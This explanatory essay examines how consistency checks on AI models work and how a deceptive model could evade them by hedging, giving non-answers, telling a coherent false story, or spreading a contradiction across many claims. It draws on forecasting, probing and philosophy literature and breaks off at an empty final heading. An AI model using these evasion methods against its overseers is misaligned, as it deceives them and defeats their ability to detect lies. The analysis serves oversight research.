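# Hedging and dispersed inconsistency as defenses against contradiction checks on AI models

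## How contradiction checks are supposed to expose a dishonest model

In a consistency check, an overseer (a person or another program) asks an AI model several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. The overseer does not need to know the right answers. Police interviewers do much the same when they ask a suspect to describe the same evening twice and compare the two accounts. Researchers use these checks on AI models mainly to find mistakes, and some hope that they will also catch lies. Consistency-based oversight means using the results of such checks to decide whether to reward, trust or flag a model.

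A model trying to deceive its overseers could respond to contradiction checks with a lie so thorough that nothing contradicts it. It may be easier to avoid saying anything definite enough to contradict, or to spread an inconsistency over so many claims that no small group of them is inconsistent. What either approach would achieve depends on what a consistency check establishes.

### Checking answers that nobody can verify

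*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) studies chess, forecasting and bail decisions because an overseer cannot grade the model's answers in these cases but may still know how the correct answers should relate to one another. No human can tell whether a chess program far stronger than any grandmaster has judged a position correctly. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2035 before then. People disagree about who should get bail, and nobody can observe what a jailed suspect would have done if released.

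A contradiction check relies on a rule that whenever the questions x₁, …, xₙ stand in some relation P, their true answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in some relation Q. The overseer picks questions for which P holds, puts them to the model and tests whether Q holds for its answers. If Q does not hold, at least one answer is wrong, but the check does not indicate which.

If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament without doing so. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and anyone can see this without knowing how good Argentina's team is.

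A single violation proves that a model has made an error, but a model that passes a thousand checks may still be wrong, as Fluri and colleagues point out about their own method. They used mainly rules that hold without exception, so that every violation would be a real error, though this meant missing some errors that looser rules might have caught. Software engineers have tested programs this way since the late 1990s and call it metamorphic testing. Fluri and colleagues applied it to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, whereas earlier work had mostly dealt with answers that were merely hard to get.

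Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess engine that scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board should leave its score unchanged. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions at random, applied several rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in score. The difference exceeded 0.05 in a fifth of the positions. In 0.09% of them, about 180 positions, it exceeded 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale.

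Then they replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which generates new positions from the ones with the largest gaps so far. Against a stronger setting of the engine, this adversarial search found up to nine times more failures than random search, with gaps above 0.75 rising from 0.01% of positions to 0.09%. It found fewer of the trivial gaps, presumably because it concentrated on the large ones. Letting the engine search more deeply before scoring a position made it more consistent, but the improvement was slow. Making the engine search eight times as much cut the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. These results are from 2023 and concern one engine, though a rival, Stockfish, had failures too. They show that the number of contradictions an overseer finds depends as much on the method used to look for them as on the model.

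The bail experiment applied the method to a question whose right answer people dispute. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model of the time, the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions altered to make each record better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record, which is inconsistent whichever decision was right.

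Developers can train on such rules as well as test with them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that consistency across related questions should itself be a training objective. Their formula has the same form as these rules, in that a relation between inputs implies a relation between outputs. One of their main examples is sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer toward an opinion the user has revealed. Each reply can look reasonable alone, so someone has to compare the replies to see the fault. Pres, Li and colleagues would keep an ordinary training objective alongside the consistency one to prevent trivial solutions. A model that gave everyone the same empty answer, for example, would never shift toward a user's opinion.

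*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a training method that already works partly like this. A language model labels a set of examples without any outside answers, and the procedure favors labels that help predict one another and don't logically contradict each other. For example, ranking text A above text B and also B above A would be a contradiction.

It is less clear how closely consistency tracks accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that more consistent forecasting models tended to be more accurate, though some of the checks were not very informative. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It improved on the checks they had optimized for, but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Consistency seems to be a fair sign of knowledge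 in a model that hasn't been pushed to be consistent, but a much weaker one in a model that has learned to pass the checks.

### From mistakes to lies

A lie differs from an error because the speaker does not believe it. Fluri and colleagues devote one sentence to extending their method to lying. They assume that it is easier to give consistent answers when telling the truth, and cite *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. That paper's central claim is that when two models debate before a human judge, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which is close to the assumption but not identical.

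The idea can be illustrated with a game in which two players argue about a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and points to the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says the green thing is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the spot, so Bob has to lie again. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. But Alice can see the picture and fits each point to Bob's last answer. An overseer with a prepared list of questions and no view of the facts has a harder job, so the game lends only modest support to what Fluri and colleagues assume.

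In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suggest why contradiction checks might favor honesty even without an opponent. An honest model can answer each question by reporting what it knows, but a model that says whatever humans will find convincing has to consider whether each answer fits its answers to other questions. It may not know which other questions the overseer will choose, and the number of possible situations is exponentially large. With enough checks, honesty might become the easiest policy to compute. They present this as a hope and then argue against it.

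A model can contradict itself without lying, even if lies tend to produce contradictions. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models puzzles about which members of an invented group can contact which others. They asked a hard question and a simpler one about the same puzzle. If a model got the hard one wrong and the simpler one right, they treated this as a sign that it was saying something it did not believe. They concede that a model that finds the hard question too difficult and guesses produces the same pattern, so they also measured whether the errors lean systematically in one direction. A model that gets both questions wrong does not contradict itself, so it counts as consistent on their first measure.

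Whether a contradiction check works also depends on which follow-up question the overseer asks. In a project from the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained language models with an automatic judge that was systematically wrong about fruit, and the models learned to say false things about fruit. One model read that apples are round, answered that they are square, and confirmed this when the researchers asked whether it was sure. An indirect question did expose a contradiction when the model said that bananas are green but suggested a banana to an artist who wanted something yellow for a still life. In another scenario, with a girl whose favorite color was yellow, the same model suggested painting an apple, which was consistent with its false claim about bananas. These are anecdotes about old models, but they suggest that not just any follow-up question will work.

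### Commitments and contradictory sets

Three definitions help locate where a lie can go undetected. A commitment is a claim that an overseer can hold the speaker to and that is definite enough for some other possible answer to contradict it. A contradictory set is a group of claims that cannot all be true. A contradictory set is minimal if the remaining claims are consistent whichever claim is removed.

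Suppose a model looks after a company's computers, and an overseer asks what happened last night. Over several questions the model states:

- The backup finished before the update began.
- The update began before the alarm went off.
- The alarm went off before the backup finished.

Each sentence is a commitment because it rules out the opposite order. Any two can be true together. The first two, for example, put the backup first and the alarm last. All three cannot be true, because the backup would have finished before it finished, so they form a minimal contradictory set. If the model adds that the alarm lasted a minute, the set is still contradictory but no longer minimal, because the overseer can drop that claim and the contradiction remains. At least one of the three original sentences is false, but the overseer cannot tell which from logic alone.

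If the model replaces its last sentence with "The alarm may have gone off around the time the backup finished," the contradiction disappears. The new sentence is a hedge, which is wording or a stated probability that weakens a commitment, whether or not the speaker is unsure. Some checks allow for hedges by design. *PICon* (2026) describes a system for interrogating models that play a human character. An evaluating program marks statements as conflicting if they cannot all be true at once, but when a statement can be read in a way that avoids the conflict, the program must choose that reading. This is a sensible protection against false positives, but it also lets vague statements through.

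An early experiment by Irving and colleagues gives some idea of how much commitment matters. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and between them revealed six pixels to a judging program that saw nothing else. The honest side won 74.4% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and 88.9% when the liar had to name its false digit in advance and stick to it.

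### The argument and the ways out of it

With these terms, the case for using consistency checks against a deceiver comes down to four premises:

1. The deceiving model commits itself to at least one false claim.
2. That claim belongs to a contradictory set of things the model says, or would say under questioning.
3. Some such set is small enough for an overseer to find.
4. The overseer does find it, by asking the questions that bring out those claims and noticing that they clash.

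If all four hold, the overseer learns that something the model said is false. To conclude that the model is dishonest, the overseer needs further evidence of the kind Wu and colleagues looked for, because honest models also contradict themselves. The argument also doesn't cover deception by selected truths, where every sentence is accurate but the overall impression is false.

Overseers can improve their search by asking more questions, or by looking for the questions most likely to expose a contradiction, as the chess researchers did. But whether there is a contradiction to find, and how many claims it involves, depends largely on what the model says, which gives a deceptive model three ways to avoid being caught.

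A dishonest model can pass every consistency check by telling a coherent false story, because the checks only compare its answers with one another. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone could establish the truth.

A dishonest model can avoid committing to a claim by hedging or by giving evasive replies, which don't definitely answer the question. The overseer then has no definite claim to compare with the model's other statements. In the example of the computers, using "may have" in one sentence was enough to remove the contradiction, and the other two sentences didn't have to change.

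A dishonest model can also make definite claims and spread the contradiction among them. An inconsistency is dispersed if its smallest contradictory set contains many claims, so that every small group of claims is consistent. What counts as small depends on how many claims the checker compares at once. The test for logical clashes in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compares labels two at a time, and a checker that compared the model's statements this way would miss the contradiction between the backup, the update and the alarm.

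## Hedged and evasive answers and what they do to consistency scores

In the example of the company's computers, a single "may have" removed a contradiction. Speakers can avoid a definite claim in other ways, but most still leave an overseer something to hold them to. Suppose the overseer asks the same model whether the backup finished before midnight.

A model asked whether a backup finished by midnight might answer, "There's a 70% chance that it did." The computer's logs can't refute this, because the answer allows for both outcomes. But the answer states a credence, the probability a speaker gives to a claim, and credences are coherent only if they obey the laws of probability together. To be coherent, the model must also give a 30% chance that the backup hadn't finished by midnight and at least a 70% chance that it had finished by 1 a.m.

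A vague answer such as "It finished late in the evening" rules out 3 p.m., but it may not rule out 8:30 p.m., because "late in the evening" has no exact starting time. If the model later gives 8:30 as the time, the overseer may suspect a contradiction but can't prove one.

Suppose a model answers "It finished at twelve," which could mean noon or midnight. Both readings are definite, and the answer commits the model to one of them. If the model then denies that anything was running around noon, the first answer can be defended as meaning midnight. The overseer has a contradiction only if the model also denies that anything was running around midnight, so it takes three statements to form a contradiction instead of the two needed with a clear answer. A debater can exploit an ambiguous term in the same way.

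A conditional answer has a similar effect. "If the network stayed up, it finished before midnight" is false only if the network stayed up and the backup was still running at midnight, so the overseer needs the model to assert both to get a contradiction. If the network went down, the answer is consistent with any outcome for the backup.

Finally, the model might give a non-answer such as "I'd have to look into that," which commits it to nothing about the backup. "I don't know" commits it to slightly more, because it is a claim about what the model knows. A model that says this and then gives the backup's finishing time to the minute has contradicted itself. Otherwise, a non-answer leaves a consistency check with nothing to compare. MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, does not count evasion as lying.

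Honest speakers use all of these forms. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is doing the job properly, and a model that doesn't know when the backup finished should say so.

Philosophers have long had rules for what an answer commits someone to. Charles Hamblin proposed in 1970 that each speaker in a dialogue should have a commitment store, a running list of what the others can hold them to. As Walton explains, Hamblin inferred commitments from what people say and do, and did not treat them as states of mind. Medieval students of logic played a game called obligationes, in which an opponent put forward propositions and a respondent had to reply "I concede it," "I deny it" or "I doubt it." According to *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (Dutilh Novaes, 2005), the respondent lost by conceding a contradictory set. Doubting a proposition added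 nothing to the record, so the respondent could concede it later without penalty. But under Walter Burley's rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* sets out, the respondent could doubt a proposition only if the earlier answers didn't settle it and he didn't know whether it was true. A much older text, an early Buddhist discourse, describes people who never commit themselves. In Access to Insight's translation, *Brahmajāla Sutta*, they meet every question with "I do not take it thus, nor do I take it in that way." Some are afraid of saying something false, some of becoming attached to a view, and some of cross-examination by clever debaters, while others are stupid. Another translation, *The Brahmā Net*, calls this "eel-wriggling." The first three groups use the same words, so a questioner can't tell from the reply which motive is behind it.

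### Ten checks and a forecaster that always says 50%

A stated probability is the easiest of these forms to study, because its effect on a consistency check can be calculated. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasting models with ten checks, putting each question to the model separately. In the table below, F(P) is the probability the forecaster gives to P. The third column shows the result if the forecaster answers 50% to every question. The last two columns give the correlation Paleka and colleagues found between violations of each check and inaccurate forecasts, first for questions from forecasting websites and then for questions based on news articles.

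| Check | What must hold | If every answer is 50% | Websites | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 1 = 1, passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 0.5 = 0.5, passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 1 = 1, passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
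| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1, passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25, passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.5 ≠ 1, fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
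| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.25 ≠ 0.5, fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.125 ≠ 0.5, fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A forecaster that always says 50% passes the Negation check, because its probabilities for rain and no rain on Saturday add up to 100%. But it fails the Cond check. It gives 50% to rain and 50% to a match being cancelled if it rains, so it should give half of 50%, or 25%, to rain and a cancelled match together. It gives 50% to that too.

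Paleka and colleagues mention that a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass Paraphrase, ExpEvidence and Negation. As the table shows, it also passes four of the other checks. No constant answer would pass all ten, because the Negation check requires the constant to be 50% and the But check requires it to be zero.

The correlations use the Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's inaccuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Cond and CondCond, which both catch a forecaster that always answers 50%, were among the checks that tracked accuracy best. Most of the checks that such a forecaster passes tracked accuracy less well, and for three of them the correlation was negative on the news questions. Perhaps a check is a better measure of a forecaster's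 knowledge if a noncommittal answer fails it. And is an exception, since it did fairly well on both sets of questions, and Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters. Part of the correlation may also arise because better models do better at everything. But general ability doesn't seem to explain all of it, as the models' error rates on a broad academic exam correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38.

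A slightly more sophisticated forecaster could pass all ten checks while being just as uninformative. It would treat every basic question as a separate coin toss, giving 50% to rain, 50% to a cancelled match, 25% to both and 75% to at least one. It would pass the Cond check because the 50% for rain times the 50% for a cancelled match given rain equals the 25% for both. It would pass the But check because the 50% for rain plus the 25% for a cancelled match without rain equals the 75% for at least one. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be hard for a forecaster to satisfy many different checks without a consistent model of the world. They may be right, but a model can be consistent without containing any information about the events being forecast.

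### What a ten-point slip costs

The table treats each check as a pass or a fail. Real forecasters rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so Paleka and colleagues also measure how serious each violation is. Their arbitrage metric treats the forecaster's probabilities as opening prices in a betting market, where a trader can move each price. If the event happens, the trader earns the logarithm of the new price minus the logarithm of the old one. If it doesn't, the same formula applies with one minus each price in place of the price. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, which is zero when the opening prices are coherent.

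Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. The second answer implies 40% for the claim, so the forecaster has in effect quoted two prices for the same thing. The trader does best by moving both to just under 45%. If the claim is true, the trader gains 0.1166 on the price that went up and loses 0.1065 on the one that went down, a profit of about 0.01. If it is false, the profit is the same. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, the general formula, using natural logarithms, is:

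V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The two answers in the example exceed 100% by ten points. The cost of a ten-point excess depends on where on the scale it occurs:

- With 50% for the claim and 60% for its negation, the score is 0.01.
- With 95% and 15%, it is 0.03.
- With 99% and 11%, it is 0.06.

The same ten-point error scores higher near the extremes because the score uses logarithms, which measure ratios. A forecaster that gives 99% to a statement and 11% to its negation has implied a probability of 1% for the negation in one answer and stated 11% in the other, an elevenfold difference. For a forecaster that says 50% and 60%, the two figures for the negation are 50% and 60%, which differ by a factor of only 1.2. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed once the score reaches 0.01. A forecaster near the middle of the scale can be off by almost ten points before it fails, but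 one that says 99% fails with an error of about three points.

They had a good reason for this choice. An earlier, linear score would have treated the pair 50% and 60% like the pair 89% and 1%, which also misses 100% by ten points, and they find this counterintuitive for many purposes. Anyone deciding whether to board a plane would care a great deal whether its chance of crashing was 1% or 11%. But if a forecaster's inconsistencies are about the same size everywhere, it can improve its score just by moving its answers toward 50%. The same is true of their second metric, which compares an inconsistency with the random noise expected in an estimate. Its penalty for a ten-point excess is about 0.14 at 50% and 60%, and 0.30 at 99% and 11%.

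A forecaster that always says 50% would average 0.042 on the arbitrage metric, where lower scores are better. This average, calculated from the metric's definition, combines 0.17 for But, 0.07 for Cond, 0.19 for CondCond and zero for the other seven checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues considered one of the best reasoning models up to that point, averaged 0.06. It also failed nearly half of its checks, whereas the constant forecaster would fail three in ten. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had a better average than the constant forecaster, at 0.030, but failed 43% of its checks. An overseer relying on these scores might well have trusted the constant forecaster, whose answers carry no information, over o1-mini.

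### Ignorance can be coherent

Those models date from 2024. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a larger group of related questions. They showed each model a stock's recent returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of two or three ranges, a total of fourteen questions, each in a separate session.

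Another measure also treats incoherence as a guaranteed trading profit, but it keeps prices fixed and limits the total bet. If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 110%, the inconsistency score is 0.05, however confident the answers are. The extra penalty for confident answers therefore comes from Paleka and colleagues' use of logarithms, and an overseer who doesn't want it can choose a different measure.

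The constant forecaster also scores badly on the larger group of questions. If it gives 50% to each of four ranges, the total is 200% and its score is 0.25, worse than that of any of the fifteen models, whose averages ran from 0.002 to 0.199. But a forecaster that gives 25% to each range, 50% to any two and 75% to any three is perfectly coherent, even if it ignores the stock's past returns. Its Brier score would be 3/14, or about 0.214, whatever the market did, which is within the real models' range of 0.197 to 0.216.

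Asking about more combinations of the same ranges would not expose this forecaster. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains why with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A trader cannot guarantee a profit by betting against a set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. This can be any distribution, including one that spreads probability evenly or one that puts it all on a single outcome. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent despite being certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%.

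The fifteen models ranked similarly on coherence and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A model can be coherent while knowing little, but these models evidently didn't get their coherence that way.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions to one model, GPT-OSS-120B, in a single query, its incoherence almost disappeared. A model given related questions together can make its answers consistent, so an overseer looking for contradictions does better to ask them separately. Not every contradiction found this way means much, though, since merely telling the same model that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its forecasts less coherent.

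### Optimizing for consistency

Paleka and colleagues tried to remove contradictions from GPT-4o mini's forecasts, and their results suggest what can go wrong when a developer optimizes for consistency. They generated related questions, found the coherent prices that a trader would move to, and used those as the new forecasts. After four rounds on the Negation check, violations of that check fell from 0.036 to 0.004. But violations of Cond rose from 0.062 to 0.131, almost twice the score of a forecaster that always answers 50%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

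Other versions did better. Four rounds on Paraphrase lowered the Brier score to 0.175, and four on ExpEvidence lowered it to 0.173 and reduced violations overall. Given these mixed results, Paleka and colleagues conclude that a model could learn to do well on a consistency metric without forecasting better. They suggest having an adversary choose the checks that the model is most likely to fail.

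Training on real outcomes is a more promising route. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a small model, Qwen3-8B, a better forecaster, then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten checks on it. Violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage metric and by 4% on the other metric, though Negation got worse. The training seems to have made the model somewhat more consistent as well as more accurate, whereas making a model consistent had not reliably improved its accuracy.

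In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts on groups of related questions for both accuracy and consistency. The training penalized inaccurate forecasts, inconsistent ones and large departures from the originals. On new questions, the revised forecasts had a 9.3% better Brier score and 82% to 90% fewer consistency violations. Two simpler methods removed every violation but did less for accuracy. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, and having a language model without this training reconcile them made the score 4% worse.

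The second model saw GPT-5.1's reasoning as well as its probabilities, and without the reasoning the gain in accuracy shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. This makes sense, because the reasoning might show which of two contradictory probabilities to change, which the probabilities alone don't. But the method also needed questions with known answers, which an overseer who turns to consistency checks often doesn't have.

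### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers ran into the same problem when they looked for a model's knowledge inside the network instead of in its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. For each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, they wrote one statement that answers yes and one that answers no. They recorded a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, for both statements. They then adjusted these numbers to remove the obvious difference between a statement ending in "yes" and one ending in "no."

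The next step was to train a probe, a small formula that turns the activations for a statement into a probability that the statement is true. Burns and colleagues had no correct answers to train it on and relied on consistency instead. If p⁺ is the probe's probability for the "yes" statement and p⁻ its probability for the "no" statement, the two should add up to 1. The training penalty for a violation was:

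(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

This is another form of the Negation check, and the same noncommittal answer satisfies it. A probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement gets a penalty of zero without having learned anything. No one intended this result, but it fully solves the problem as stated.

Burns and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, for lack of confidence, equal to the square of the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻. A probe that hedges by giving 0.5 to both statements now receives a penalty of 0.25. The second penalty doesn't work alone either, because a probe could make it zero by giving both statements a probability of zero. The sum of the two penalties is zero only if the probe gives 1 to one statement and 0 to the other.

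The method worked fairly well on the models of the time. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When the researchers put a series of wrong answers before the question, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. This was encouraging for anyone hoping to find out what a model knows when its answers don't reflect it.

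But the two penalties only make the probe give definite answers, not necessarily true ones. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true also has a penalty of zero. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two labelings was more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose between them that could in principle work without labels.

The probe also doesn't have to track truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. It can instead track any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal. If the probe answers a confident yes to every question that mentions one and a confident no to all the others, its answers are consistent and confident, so both penalties are zero. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues also found that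 methods of this kind picked up whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, even when that feature wasn't knowledge.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to an unstated assumption in contrast-consistent search. The method removes the difference between "yes" and "no" endings because it is the most prominent one, then assumes that truth is the next most prominent. Work on the method has continued, for example in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), but the objection stands. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) repeats it in a review of earlier work. The review also covers probes that, unlike contrast-consistent search, were trained on correct answers. Those probes could recover what a model knew nearly as well when it answered untruthfully as when it answered truthfully.

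### What can reward commitment

There is a well-established way to make hedging costly without encouraging false confidence. A proper scoring rule is a way of grading probabilities under which forecasters expect the best score if they report their real credence. The Brier score is one. Suppose a speaker's credence in a claim is b and the speaker reports r. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false, so the penalty the speaker should expect is:

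b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term doesn't depend on the report r, and the term before it is smallest when r equals b, so the expected penalty is lowest when speakers report what they believe. A speaker who is 80% sure should expect a penalty of 0.16 for saying so, 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for hedging at 50%.

A proper scoring rule can also handle non-answers if the overseer scores them as 50%. The penalty for a non-answer is then 0.25. An honest report of belief b has an expected penalty of b(1 − b), which is at most 0.25, so speakers would gain nothing by refusing to answer. Existing benchmarks differ on whether to reward or punish abstaining.

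To penalize a model for misreporting its credence in a claim, an overseer has to find out whether the claim is true, but not for every question. If the truth comes out for one question in a hundred and the model can't predict which one, reporting its real credence is still the best policy for all of them, because the expected penalty for each answer is simply divided by a hundred. This could work for forecasts, many of which resolve within months, but not for questions like the bail decisions, whose right answers never come to light. A model that can recognize which questions nobody will check also has no reason to answer those honestly.

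An overseer who doesn't know the true answers could still reward confidence, as Burns and colleagues in effect did. Applied to a model's answers, their second penalty is the square of r or of 1 − r, whichever is smaller, where r is the probability the model reports. A model that is 80% sure and reports 80% gets a penalty of 0.04, but the penalty would be zero if it claimed to be certain of either the answer or its opposite. A model that is only 55% sure can also avoid the penalty by reporting 100%, so the penalty rewards overclaiming.

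Consistency checks would not correct this, since a confident false story can be coherent. The bonus does make a model that would otherwise hedge give definite answers, and a definite falsehood is easier to refute than a 50% estimate if outside evidence turns up. Until then, the overseer can no longer tell what the model knows from what it thinks is only slightly more likely than not.

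## Inconsistency spread over many claims

A model that gives definite answers can still pass a consistency check if the contradiction among its answers involves more claims than the checker compares at once. Suppose a model reports that a company's shipment weighed less than 90 tonnes in each of the twelve months of a year, and that the year's total was 1,100 tonnes. None of these thirteen claims is hedged. But twelve shipments of less than 90 tonnes weigh less than 1,080 tonnes together, so at least one claim is false.

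An overseer who leaves out any one of the thirteen claims finds no contradiction. Without the claim about January, the January shipment could have weighed 121 tonnes and the others 89 tonnes each, which adds up to 1,100. The same is true for every other month. Without the claim about the total, all twelve shipments could have weighed 89 tonnes. The thirteen claims are therefore a minimal contradictory set, and a checker that compares twelve or fewer at a time will pass the report.

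Anyone who thinks to add up the months will find this contradiction in a minute. In a longer report, though, the thirteen claims might be scattered among a thousand others, and the overseer might not know which ones to check together.

### How sure a speaker can be of every claim

If the model gives a probability for each claim, the inconsistency can disappear. It can be 92% sure of each of the thirteen claims without breaking any law of probability.

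Thirteen possible versions of the year show why. In the first, the January shipment weighed 121 tonnes and the other eleven weighed 89 each. In the second, the February shipment was the one that weighed 121 tonnes, and so on through December. In the last version, every shipment weighed 89 tonnes and the total was only 1,068. Exactly one of the model's claims is false in each version, and it is a different claim each time. A speaker who thinks the thirteen versions equally likely gives every claim a credence of 12/13, or 92.3%. These credences are coherent because they all come from one probability distribution.

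At most twelve of the thirteen claims can be true, so the expected number of true claims is at most twelve. This expected number is also the sum of the speaker's thirteen credences, so the credences can't all exceed 12/13, and if they are equal, none of them can.

The same proof works for any minimal contradictory set of n claims. Because the set is minimal, the claims that remain after removing any one of them can all be true together. For each claim, then, there is a possible situation in which that claim is false and all the others are true. Giving each of these n situations a probability of 1/n makes the credence in every claim:

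1 − 1/n

If n claims cannot all be true, at most n − 1 of them can be true at once, so a credence held equally in each claim cannot coherently exceed (n − 1)/n. In *On the Measure of Conflicts*, Hunter and Konieczny (2010) credit this result to Knight, who in 2002 proposed measuring the consistency of a group of claims by the highest probability that can coherently be assigned to every claim at once. Fully consistent claims score 1 on Knight's measure, and a group that includes a self-contradictory claim scores 0.

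If a model reports 95% confidence in every claim in a minimal contradictory set, its credences are incoherent only if the set has fewer than 20 members. At 99% confidence, they are incoherent only if the set has fewer than 100.

A speaker can also spread the doubt unevenly across the claims. If the doubt about a claim is 100% minus the credence in it, the doubts across a contradictory set must add up to at least 100%, for the same reason as before. A model with 99% credence in each of the twelve monthly claims has 12 points of doubt about them in total, so its doubt about the stated total must be at least 88% for its credences to be coherent.

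A model may score very low on a measure of incoherence even when it states all the claims as certain. Andrews and Sarkar's score is the profit a trader can guarantee with a limited total bet. For n claims held with the same credence, it equals that credence minus (1 − 1/n). A model that is certain of both a claim and its negation scores 0.5, while one that is certain of all thirteen claims about the shipments scores only 1/13, or 0.077. Several of the language models they tested averaged higher than that on ordinary questions about stock prices.

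### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers have discussed beliefs of this kind since the 1960s. Henry Kyburg's 1961 lottery paradox concerns a fair lottery with, say, a thousand tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But it is also reasonable to believe that one of the tickets will win, and these 1,001 beliefs form a minimal contradictory set.

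Hunter and Konieczny illustrate Knight's measure with the lottery, and remark that with millions of tickets there is intuitively almost no conflict. But their figures are off by one. They give a three-ticket lottery a score of 2/3. Such a lottery involves four claims (three that a particular ticket will lose and one that some ticket will win), so the result they credit to Knight gives 3/4.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, a writer has checked every statement in a long book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. The writer's beliefs can't all be true, although admitting to mistakes seems more reasonable than claiming to have made none.

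Kyburg and Makinson both concluded that a rational person can hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Kyburg gave up the principle that anyone who accepts two claims must also accept the claim that both are true. A person can then accept each of the 1,001 claims about the lottery without having to accept an outright contradiction.

Others wanted to keep beliefs consistent. John Pollock argued that the reasons for believing that each lottery ticket will lose defeat one another, so we shouldn't believe that any particular ticket will lose. This is plausible for a lottery, where we can still say that each ticket will very probably lose. It is much less plausible for the preface, where the same reasoning would seem to leave the author unable to believe anything in the book. Richard Jeffrey preferred to replace all-or-nothing belief with credences. This removes the paradox because the credences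 are coherent, but people and models still make unqualified statements, and an overseer has to decide how to treat them.

The preface case is probably the better guide for overseers. An honest expert who is 95% sure of each of a thousand claims should expect about fifty to be false, and some of those may well contradict others. An overseer who treated every such contradiction as a sign of lying would penalize honest experts for writing long reports. The shipments case is less excusable, because a model that copied its figures from the company's records has no obvious reason to be 8% unsure of each month's figure.

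### What spot checks miss

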